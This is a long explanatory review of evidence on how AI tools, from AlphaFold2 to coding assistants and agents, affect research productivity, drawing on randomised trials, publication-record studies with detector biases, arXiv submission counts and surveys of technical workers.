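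A tool that raises the chance of success to 70 per cent for the familiar protein and 50 per cent for the unfamiliar one changes these values to 70 and 100, so the researcher switches to the unfamiliar protein. A tool that raises the chances to 90 and 25 per cent changes the values to 90 and 50, which makes the familiar protein even more attractive. Both tools help with both projects, but a tool widens research if it raises the chance of success proportionally more for unfamiliar projects, and narrows it if the proportional increase is larger for familiar ones.

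Sun and colleagues argue that AlphaFold2 widened research because it works well even for proteins with no close relative whose structure is known. Molecular replacement with experimental templates narrowed it, because the method helped only when scientists had already solved a similar structure. An AI assistant might also narrow research by helping most with well-documented problems, or it might widen research by making unfamiliar fields much easier to enter.

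Other evidence contradicts their findings about experiments. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold2 predicted confidently. For proteins it predicted confidently in full, AlphaFold2 raised the number of new experimental structures by 41 per cent. Additional structures of already solved proteins rose by 64 per cent, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. The first structures that scientists did produce were more often of proteins similar to solved ones.

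The 41 per cent gain is also relative, so it does not contradict Hill and Stein's finding that the total stayed nearly constant. The disagreement about novelty is harder to resolve. Mohnen and Gans have a comparison group, which Sun and colleagues' analysis of experiments lacks. But proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well differ from other proteins in many ways, including how much scientists already knew about them, and statistical adjustment may not account for all of these differences.

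Qian (2026), as Hill and Stein summarise it, found that structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well, especially those that few other scientists needed. Hill and Stein saw little sign of this shift across all experiments. The average confidence of the corresponding predictions fell by only about one point out of 100. Qian compared proteins within narrow classes, which can reveal shifts that don't show up in an overall average.

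These results would be consistent if scientists stopped solving basic shapes that AlphaFold2 already provides and instead studied well-known proteins in more detail. Mohnen and Gans did find more structures of proteins in alternative shapes or with other molecules attached. But this shift would not explain why Sun and colleagues found more novelty than the old trend predicted. AlphaFold2 probably led other biologists to work on less-studied proteins, but its effect on the novelty of experiments is uncertain.

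### Drug research and the remaining bottlenecks

Many people hoped that AlphaFold2 would speed up the search for new drugs. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so an early step is to test which molecules attach to the protein of interest. Hill and Stein counted the published results of such tests and found no significant increase after AlphaFold2 for proteins whose structures were previously unsolved, relative to those already solved.

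The estimated gain is 2 per cent, but the standard error is consistent with anything from a 22 per cent fall to a 34 per cent rise. Drug research could therefore have responded as strongly as basic research without the study detecting it. The result rules out a very large increase in published tests up to 2024, but not a moderate one, and pharmaceutical companies keep many of their tests secret.

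A small response would still make sense, because researchers need evidence that a protein plays a role in a disease before they test molecules, and getting that evidence usually requires experiments in cells and animals. AlphaFold2 helped most with the proteins biologists knew least about. Hill and Stein found that papers linking unsolved proteins to disease had increased by 2024, so more drug research may follow.

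Another possibility is that scientists had already solved the structures of the proteins that matter for medicine. Hill and Stein doubt this because a US government programme estimated that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins and that approved drugs target only about 15 per cent of them.

For a biologist who needs only a protein's basic shape, AlphaFold2 replaced months of work with a free download. Despite this large speed-up on one task, research on proteins that gained a structure this way rose by only 16 to 25 per cent relative to other proteins, and part of that increase probably came from researchers switching from other subjects. Once the structure was available, the bottleneck became finding out what the protein does.

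The effect should be smaller still on the time it takes to develop a drug, typically 10 to 15 years, because the animal studies and clinical trials take as long as before. If solving a structure takes one year of a 12-year project and nothing else can happen during that year, an instant prediction shortens the project to 11 years, an R&D speed-up of only 9 per cent.

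## Randomised trials of AI assistants

Selection effects may have biased many of the estimates for earlier tools, such as BITNET and AlphaFold2. Randomised trials assign the tool by chance, so their estimates don't depend on an assumption of parallel trends. The standard error shows how much chance differences between the two groups could affect the estimate.

Trials have other weaknesses. Someone has to recruit the participants and usually pay them, so most trials are small. Participants must finish their tasks before the trial ends, so the tasks tend to take hours, while research projects take months or years. AI models also improve so quickly that the tools in a trial are often out of date by the time the results appear.

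### Trials that found gains in coding

The first trials gave programmers short, artificial tasks. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of how AI assistants affect software maintenance, describes a trial in which Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types, took 56 per cent less time, a task speed-up of about 2.3. In a six-week trial at ANZ Bank, about 100 people solved programming problems 42 per cent faster with an assistant.

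Trials in ordinary jobs are rarer. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three, in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers in 2022 and 2023. It measured output in pull requests, which are pieces of finished code submitted for colleagues to review. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26 per cent more pull requests a week. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 per cent.

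The estimate is imprecise despite the large sample, partly because many developers ignored the offer. Only 8.5 per cent of the developers Microsoft invited signed up in the first two weeks. To estimate the effect on users, Cui and colleagues essentially divided the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in use. If 40 per cent of the invited group use the tool and the group's average output rises by 10 per cent, the users gained 25 per cent on average, assuming the invitation had no effect on the others. Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies the error by 2.5.

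Microsoft sent reminders in February 2023, and use rose to 42.5 per cent. By April, developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the trial early.

Cui and colleagues also used the same data to estimate the gain in pull requests by difference-in-differences, ignoring the random assignment and comparing developers who took up Copilot with those who had not. Comparing this estimate with the randomised one provides a rare check on the method. The table shows both estimates, with standard errors in percentage points.

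| Company | Using random assignment | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% (13) | +8% (2) |
| Accenture | +18% (19) | +53% (9) |
| Unnamed manufacturer | +54% (43) | +2% (2) |
| Combined | +26% (10) | +6% (2) |

The difference-in-differences estimates look far more precise than the randomised ones, but they may be biased. They are lower than the randomised estimates at two companies and much higher at the third, so no single correction for selection effects would fix them. However, the randomised estimates are too noisy to prove that the two methods disagree at any one company. Studies of BITNET were less exposed to selection effects because they compared universities that joined at different times, rather than individuals who chose to use the network.

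Less experienced developers gained more from Copilot. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the code after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture the success rate for compiling code fell by 17 per cent. In a non-randomised study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that large gains in coding came with smaller gains in the software people release and use.

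### METR's 2025 trial

Developers with AI may split the same work into smaller pull requests, so the number of pull requests can rise without any more work being done. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance and measuring how long each one took. They ran the trial at METR between February and June 2025.

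METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

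Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, a task speed-up of 0.84. The simple difference in average times was 34 per cent, but by chance the tasks with AI were somewhat harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' forecasts, made before random assignment, of how long each task would take without AI.

Few people expected this result. Economists predicted that AI would cut the METR developers' time by 39 per cent, and machine-learning experts predicted 38 per cent. Earlier trials had found gains, including a 21 per cent saving of time in a trial at Google. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that the Google trial involved 96 engineers.

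Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and it often missed the projects' unwritten conventions. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up what it wrote. These reasons don't apply to someone starting a small project or working with unfamiliar code, as AI researchers often do. Later models are also much more capable, so the trial's measure of speed is now mainly of historical interest.

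Before the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. After the trial, they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent, a task speed-up of 1.25. The measured figure was 0.84, meaning that AI had slowed them down. Their estimate was about one and a half times that figure.

The participants' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had some ability to judge time, but they misjudged how much AI contributed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for taking less time.

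This gap comes from 16 people using one generation of tools, so it would be wrong to divide every reported gain by 1.5. But the gap is a good reason to distrust estimates that have no comparison group. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists who had written a report with an AI assistant all estimated that it made them at least twice as fast, and 31 per cent said more than ten times. There is no way to check these estimates because no other group wrote the same report without AI.

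### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. A minus sign in the table means tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Task speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
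| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so the trial alone does not show that AI made these developers faster. METR still thinks it probably did, and by more than the estimates in the table, because the trial had three faults.

The most serious problem was that some developers refused to work without AI, as described in the first section. The table below shows how much this can matter. Suppose ten developers each have a task that takes 10 hours without AI. AI saves six of them 1 hour each and the other four 5 hours each.

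| Who takes part | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 | 74 | 26% |
| The six who gain least and one other | 70 | 59 | 16% |
| Only the six who gain least | 60 | 54 | 10% |

Each figure is correct for the people who took part. Random assignment makes the comparison among them fair, but it doesn't make them typical of people who chose not to take part. Similarly, the tasks in a trial may not be typical if participants hold some back. One developer told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

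The first trial also had this problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Even in early 2025, then, AI's effect on developers' work as a whole may have been better than the measured 19 per cent slowdown.

Dropping a task after it has been randomly assigned is worse, because it biases the comparison between the two groups. Suppose AI halves the time every task takes. Three tasks would take 1, 1 and 4 hours without AI, and three similar tasks would take 0.5, 0.5 and 2 hours with it. If the developer abandons the 4-hour task, the average is 1 hour in both groups and AI appears to have no effect. METR's correction for expected difficulty should reduce this error, but it can't remove it if developers abandon tasks that turn out to be harder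 than they expected. One developer in the follow-up finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

The second fault was that METR cut pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably put off the developers who had the most to lose by working without AI. The cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, because some developers who refused at 50 dollars might have accepted at 150. The refusals are therefore not a simple measure of how much AI had improved.

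The third was that some developers ran several AI agents at once. An agent is an assistant that carries out a whole task by itself. Suppose two tasks would take an hour each by hand, but a developer using agents switches between them and finishes both in one hour. If the developer records an hour for each, the trial shows no gain, although the developer did twice as much work. Recording half an hour for each would give the right answer, but people find it hard to work out afterwards how they divided their attention.

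*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed data from METR's follow-up to examine how much the tasks developers held back might matter. It estimated that AI saved 6 per cent of the time across all developers. The saving was 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5 per cent on the rest. This supports METR's view that the tasks held back would have shown larger gains.

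The support is limited, though. TFD gives no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger gap. AI can save an hour only on a fairly long task, so the difference may reflect task length as much as developers' insight into where AI helps.

TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing from the data, and that the missing ones resembled those in the data with the largest gains. The estimated saving rose to 20 per cent, a task speed-up of 1.25. The true saving could be higher, because the missing tasks could have gained more than any that developers submitted. For example, a missing task that would take 2 hours with AI instead of 20 without it would have a task speed-up of 10.

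METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially but that this kind of trial is no longer reliable. The first conclusion is plausible, but it rests largely on interviews and the likely direction of the trial's bias. One remedy is to give everyone the same tasks, though this makes the tasks less like real work. Bennett (2026) has registered such a trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, which will also test whether the benefit of AI increases with expertise.

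### Trials on research tasks

Besides writing code, AI researchers reproduce published results, often before building on them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this task using 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences. Five people tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, using the original code and data. They worked with an AI agent running GPT-5.4 on half of their papers and without AI on the other half.

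Work without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The true task speed-up was probably higher, because five of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of those with AI did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, a person started the agent and it then did all the work.

This trial provides stronger evidence of a large task speed-up than METR's trials do, but for a narrower task. The code already existed, the target was clear, and the participants were not experts on each paper. They were also among the study's authors, and they knew when they were using AI. Nadgir and colleagues did not independently check whether the reproductions were correct, so the trial measures speed more than useful output. If reproducing results takes a tenth of a researcher's time, a task speed-up of 2.11 gives a researcher uplift of only about 1.06.

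AI can do less of the work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of procedures used in making viruses. All of them could search the internet, and a random half could also use leading AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the main series, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

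These percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the procedures and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical procedure by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through most procedures. For growing cells, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

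AI was less useful for assembling DNA, where it often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who have not used a tool for a job may therefore overrate it even more than its users do.

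In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. AI research is also done mostly on computers, so this result may be the better guide to it, though AI researchers are not novices and still have to wait for experiments to run.

Other projects are less useful for forecasting. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes 12 researchers who worked with AI for 100 minutes, but there was no comparison group working without AI, so it cannot estimate AI's effect. A widely quoted 2024 paper reported that AI had helped scientists at a materials company discover 44 per cent more materials and file 39 per cent more patents, according to The Decoder. The paper was written by a doctoral student at MIT, which disowned it in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) and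 said it had no confidence in the data.

### AI feedback on scientists' papers

The largest trial, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), tested AI feedback on preprints that scientists had posted in the first half of 2024. The researchers chose half of the preprints at random. Scientists whose preprints were chosen got an e-mail with a link to an AI-written review, suggestions for a new title and a grammar check, while the rest got nothing.

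The analysis covers 31,020 papers and 45,466 authors in 133 countries and regions. Wang and colleagues left out papers that already had a new version when the feedback was sent. This does not bias the comparison, because the feedback could not have affected those revisions.

Over the next month, authors who received feedback posted 0.044 revisions per paper, compared with 0.039 for the others. That is about 13 per cent more, but only one extra revision for every 200 papers, or fewer than 80 in the whole trial. The average includes authors who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the feedback was probably larger.

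There were signs that the additional revisions included more changes to content, and they do not seem to have been mainly corrections of grammar and layout. Wang and colleagues treat the evidence of content changes as exploratory, and they did not measure whether the papers improved. Some authors may have revised their papers only because an e-mail reminded them of the work, and the trial had no group that received an e-mail without feedback.

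The feedback also made authors slightly more likely to use AI later. Among those who had used it little before, detection software classified 15.0 per cent of the text in their later abstracts as AI-written, compared with 14.2 per cent for authors who got no feedback. Such software makes errors, but random assignment should make those errors about equally common in both groups.

Revisions rose by about 20 per cent among authors based only in countries where English is not an official language. They rose by similar amounts among authors early in their careers and among those with fewer well-cited papers. There was no significant effect among more established authors. BITNET similarly did more for scientists outside elite universities. But an effect can be significant in only one of two groups even if it is the same size in both. The contrast is clearest for language, because the estimated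 effect for authors in English-speaking countries was close to zero.

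## Publication records since language models arrived

Publication records cover millions of papers over many years, so they can show whether researchers finish more projects, which trials of AI assistants are too short to do because they last only hours or weeks. But nobody keeps a list of which researchers use AI, so most studies infer it from the papers themselves. Much of the doubt about their results comes from this inference.

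### Output after researchers began writing with AI

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). To learn what AI writing looks like, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with the originals. They then used the differences to score later abstracts.

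Kusumegi and colleagues counted a researcher as an adopter from the first month in which one of the researcher's abstracts scored above a threshold. They compared adopters' output before and after that month with the output of similar researchers who had no such abstract. They left out the core AI subfields, which were growing quickly anyway.

After researchers adopted language models, their output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN. The gains ranged from 43 to 89 per cent for researchers with Asian names working in Asia, and from 24 to 46 per cent for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

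Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption from a researcher's first flagged paper makes output appear to rise even if AI has no effect. Suppose a researcher posts one paper in half of all months and three in the other half, an average of two, and a detector flags 30 per cent of papers at random. A month with three papers is more likely to contain a flagged one, so months without a flag average only 1.66 papers. The analysis uses the month before the first flag as its baseline, and that month never contains a flag. Later months average the usual two papers, so output appears to rise by 21 per cent.

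Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the arXiv analysis and replaced the AI detector with triggers unrelated to AI. They also ran the detector on papers from before ChatGPT. The table converts their average estimates to percentages.

| What counted as "adoption" | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| First abstract with AI-like wording | 43% |
| First abstract with the word "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
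| First paper flagged at random | 35% |
| First abstract with AI-like wording, before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

Renault and colleagues conclude that this method cannot reveal whether AI affects output. The false gain grows with the share of papers the detector flags. In their simplest model, flagging 20 per cent of papers produces a false gain of 25 per cent, and flagging 40 per cent produces one of 67 per cent. If the detector flags a larger share of abstracts by authors who write in a second language, those authors will seem to gain more from AI even if everyone gains equally.

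Selection probably also inflates the measured gain, since researchers who already publish more may be more likely to use AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated AI use from word frequencies in 1.1 million papers and found more of it among first authors who post preprints more often. Other errors make the gain look too small. Kusumegi and colleagues' detector is applied only to abstracts and misses AI text that authors have edited heavily, so some researchers counted as non-users did use AI.

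### Matched authors and restricted countries

Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, studied peer-reviewed articles in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025. They started with 65 words that earlier studies had linked to AI, such as "delve", and kept the 12 whose use had at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. Authors counted as AI-assisted writers if these words made up a larger share of their titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release than before it. With this method, the researchers did not have to determine when each author started using AI.

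They matched each of 53,709 such authors to another with a similar publication history, career length and linguistic background. The AI-assisted writers published 19 per cent more than their matches in 2023, 42 per cent more in 2024 and 72 per cent in 2025. Since the authors had averaged 0.64 papers in 2022, the gain for 2025 is about one extra paper every two years. The average rank of the journals rose by about 1 per cent.

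These estimates may also be too high, because matching authors on past output can't remove a bias that arises later. An author whose earlier abstracts contained none of the 12 words counts as an AI-assisted writer if a single later abstract contains one, so authors with more later papers have more chances to qualify. If half of these authors publish one paper after 2022 and half publish three, and 30 per cent of abstracts contain one of the words by chance, those who qualify will average 2.4 papers and the rest 1.7, a gap of 43 per cent without any help from AI. Filimonovic and colleagues tried several other definitions of an AI-assisted writer, which gave gains of 52 to 88 per cent for 2025, but changing the threshold or the list of words may not remove this bias.

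*AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found a much weaker link between AI use and publication output. It measured how much AI text each scientist used, based on the full text of more than two million biomedical papers. Scientists with the largest increases in AI text published only slightly more than others. This may be because biomedical research depends on experiments, which better writing tools do not speed up.

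Comparing countries where ChatGPT is blocked with countries where it is available would not compare non-users with users. OpenAI blocks access in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, but *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where it was prohibited. According to Filimonovic and colleagues, later work by Bao and colleagues found that preprints written with ChatGPT attracted more views and downloads, but were not cited more or published in better journals.

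### Researchers who use AI as a method

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, since published in *Nature*), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for AI in researchers' methods instead of their prose. They trained a language model to identify papers that used techniques such as neural networks from their titles and abstracts. It identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75 per cent of the 41.3 million published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 that they examined. Most of the period predates ChatGPT, so the results mainly concern specialised tools for analysing data.

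Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. But anyone who published even one AI paper counted as a user, so prolific scientists were more likely to qualify, just as they were among the newcomers who used Kinect. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and effect.

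AI users also led their first project sooner, after 7.33 years on average compared with 8.70 years for other scientists. The sample may explain part of this gap, because Hao and colleagues excluded anyone still publishing after 2022. A scientist who started in 2015 could count as a project leader only by leading a project within about seven years, while one who started in 1985 could have taken 20. Since most AI papers are recent, AI users would seem to advance faster even if AI had not helped them.

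Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than other papers in the same fields. They represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together, and measured how widely random batches were spread. Some of the difference may arise because papers that share a method tend to resemble one another, and AI papers were too small a share of the total to have narrowed a whole field by much. Citations give stronger evidence of crowding. Papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many groups worked separately on the same popular problems, often ones with plenty of data.

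Other AI tools may broaden research, as AlphaFold2 probably did for biologists who study what proteins do. Kusumegi and colleagues used the February 2023 launch of an AI chat service in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, as a natural experiment. They compared the arXiv documents that people reached through Bing and through Google, before and after the launch. Bing users' visits to books rose by 26 per cent relative to Google users', and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited. This comparison does not depend on detecting AI text, but it does not show what people did with the documents they opened.

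### Paper counts without a detector

Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, avoided the detection problem by counting all the papers posted to arXiv each month (Contaldi 2026). Outside computer science, submissions grew by 8.1 per cent a year between January 2022 and November 2025, close to arXiv's long-run rate of about 9 per cent. If 30 per cent of authors had adopted AI and each had produced 36 per cent more papers, the total would have risen by about 11 per cent. A gradual rise of that size would fit this trend only if growth from other causes had slowed. AI chatbots therefore probably had little effect on the total number of papers in these fields before late 2025.

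Growth then sped up sharply between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released models that could work on long tasks by themselves. Over the following months, submissions outside computer science were 17 per cent above their earlier trend. The table shows how much January-to-September submissions grew from a year earlier, excluding papers also listed under computer science.

| Field | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
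|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6% | +44% |
| Theoretical particle physics | +4% | +22% |
| Condensed matter physics | +9% | +17% |
| Astrophysics | +12% | +14% |
| Experimental particle physics | +14% | +11% |
| Quantitative biology | +20% | −3% |

Growth accelerated most in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk. The contrast between theorists and experimenters in particle physics is especially useful because the two groups share conferences, funding and publishing habits. The pattern fits a bottleneck, since an AI agent can write a proof but cannot make a particle detector collect data faster. However, the agents became available to every field at once, so the evidence that they caused the increase rests on its timing and on these differences between fields.

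In mathematics, monthly submissions doubled from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. About two-thirds of the growth came from more authors and only 18 per cent from more papers per author. Single-author papers rose by about 70 per cent in both mathematics and condensed matter physics in the first nine months of 2026. They rose by 44 per cent even in quantitative biology, where the total number of papers fell. Some researchers may now use AI for work they would once have given to a colleague or student.

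The figures for AI research are hard to interpret. Papers in arXiv's main AI category were already growing by 47 per cent a year before the agents arrived, and the rate did not increase afterwards. Contaldi used computer science as a comparison group and estimated that the agents raised output in other fields by 11.6 percentage points more than in computer science. But computer scientists had the same agents, so this difference does not show how much AI helped either group.

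### More papers than results

The number of papers can grow faster than the number of discoveries. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 100 contain a useful result. Writing then becomes so much easier that researchers publish 2,000 papers a year, of which 110 contain a useful result. If reviewers spend 15 hours on each paper, their total work doubles from 15,000 to 30,000 hours a year, while the number of useful results rises by 10%.

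| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Useful results | 100 | 110 |
| Papers per useful result | 10 | 18 |
| Hours of review per useful result | 150 | 273 |

Counting papers would show that output had doubled, although the number of useful results had risen by only a tenth. The field could even end up worse off if review becomes the bottleneck. Reviewers who still have time for only 1,000 papers, and cannot tell beforehand which are useful, would find about 55 useful results instead of 100.

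Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. The preprints they studied had at most 18 months to be accepted, so papers still under review at slow journals were counted as failures. But reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same reversal, so reviewers can no longer treat polished prose as a sign of careful work.

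Nobody has measured how closely the real numbers match the example. Filimonovic and colleagues' results suggest that many of the extra papers are respectable, since the number of papers by AI-assisted writers in the top 5 per cent of journals rose by 81 per cent in 2025. But journals have limited space, so some of these papers may have displaced work by other authors. Contaldi says that submission counts can't show whether mathematicians have established twice as many results.

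Contaldi's own paper shows how quickly some research can now be done. An AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote a complete draft in under four hours. Contaldi estimates that this work would otherwise have taken at least a working week. The paper also shows that research produced this quickly can be useful.

The load on moderators is easier to document. Boboris reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. These submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. In October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, and rejected papers count towards the limit. Contaldi found no visible fall in submissions in the first three weeks of the limit, probably because most authors post only one or two papers a month.

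ArXiv had already restricted review articles and opinion pieces in computer science, which 404 Media attributes to a flood of AI-generated papers. It also introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI text they have not checked, such as a paper that still contains a chatbot's offer to make changes (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*). SocArXiv, an archive for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months. Its director, Cohen (2026), explained that this was to relieve moderators and allow time to write a policy. These measures show that moderators are overstretched, but they don't show what share of the new papers should be rejected.

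Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's limit makes the amount of science on record depend on moderators' time rather than on how much science people do. AI could take over some of the checking. Contaldi cites an estimate that 21 per cent of the reviews for a major machine-learning conference in late 2025 were written entirely by AI. If those reviews are unreliable, the bottleneck only moves to readers, who have to check the papers themselves.

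### Which researchers gained

AI writing has spread fastest among researchers who have the most difficulty with English. Liu and colleagues estimate that after ChatGPT's release, the share of AI-generated sentences in biomedical papers rose from 4 to 19 per cent in non-English-speaking countries and from 6 to 17 per cent in English-speaking countries. The starting figures are probably mostly detection errors, because few papers could have contained AI text by then. The increase was also larger among early-career scientists, those with fewer publications and citations, and those outside the world's top 100 institutions.

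Studies of style show a similar pattern. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 21 million abstracts and found that the language had changed most among scholars working where English is not the native language. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-assisted papers from non-English-speaking countries were becoming more like American papers in style, especially in lower-impact journals.

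It is less certain whether these researchers also gained more output. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch found larger gains among authors within seven years of their first publication and in countries whose languages differ most from English, and Kusumegi and colleagues' results by name and region are consistent with this. But both studies infer AI use from wording, which could exaggerate the gains of whichever group's papers the detector flags most often. The randomised trial of AI feedback is better evidence because it did not need to detect who used AI. It found more revisions among authors in non-English-speaking countries, although revisions are a much smaller achievement than new papers.

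This partly resembles the effect of BITNET, which helped scientists outside the elite universities most. BITNET helped capable researchers who had few colleagues nearby, and AI writing tools may help those who struggle to write in English. But Liu and colleagues compare only the top 100 institutions with all the others, so their results cannot show whether the middle tier gained more than the bottom. They also measure each tier's use of AI text, not the resulting output. The author-level studies leave out people who published nothing before or after ChatGPT's release, many of whom probably work at the institutions with the fewest resources.

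## Surveys and internal records from AI companies

AI companies keep much of their research secret, so publication records cover little of it. Evidence about these companies comes instead from their own records, surveys of their technical staff, and tests of how well AI models do research. This evidence is more recent than most of the trials, but almost none of it compares people who have AI with similar people who do not.

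### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

AI can increase researchers' speed more than the value of their output, because people use it for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with. Suppose a researcher works 160 hours a month and, with AI, finishes tasks that would have taken 480 hours by hand. The researcher's speed has tripled. But suppose half of those 480 hours are for tasks like the dashboard in the first section, which are worth only a third as much per hour as normal work. The month's output is worth 240 plus 80, or 320 hours of normal work, so its value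 has only doubled. Value is the better measure of researcher uplift, though people find it harder to judge.

METR asked about value in three ways, partly to see whether the answers agreed. Someone who says a month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say they would have produced about half as much value in a month without it. The answers to these two questions differed noticeably, so a forecaster who used 1.4 and one who used 2 would disagree mostly because of how METR phrased the question.

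The median respondent estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. The 2025 estimate is close to the speedup that developers in METR's trial that spring believed they had gotten from AI, which had actually slowed them down. The survey covered different people and a wider range of work, but the developers' mistake is a reason to doubt the later estimates too.

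METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff gave more realistic answers because they knew about the earlier trial, but they may be overcorrecting, or AI may be less useful for their work. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

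Selection effects may be large, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR e-mailed took part, and people enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply. Respondents seem to value the tools, since the median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep them for a month. But nobody had to pay, and METR considers this weak evidence about productivity.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

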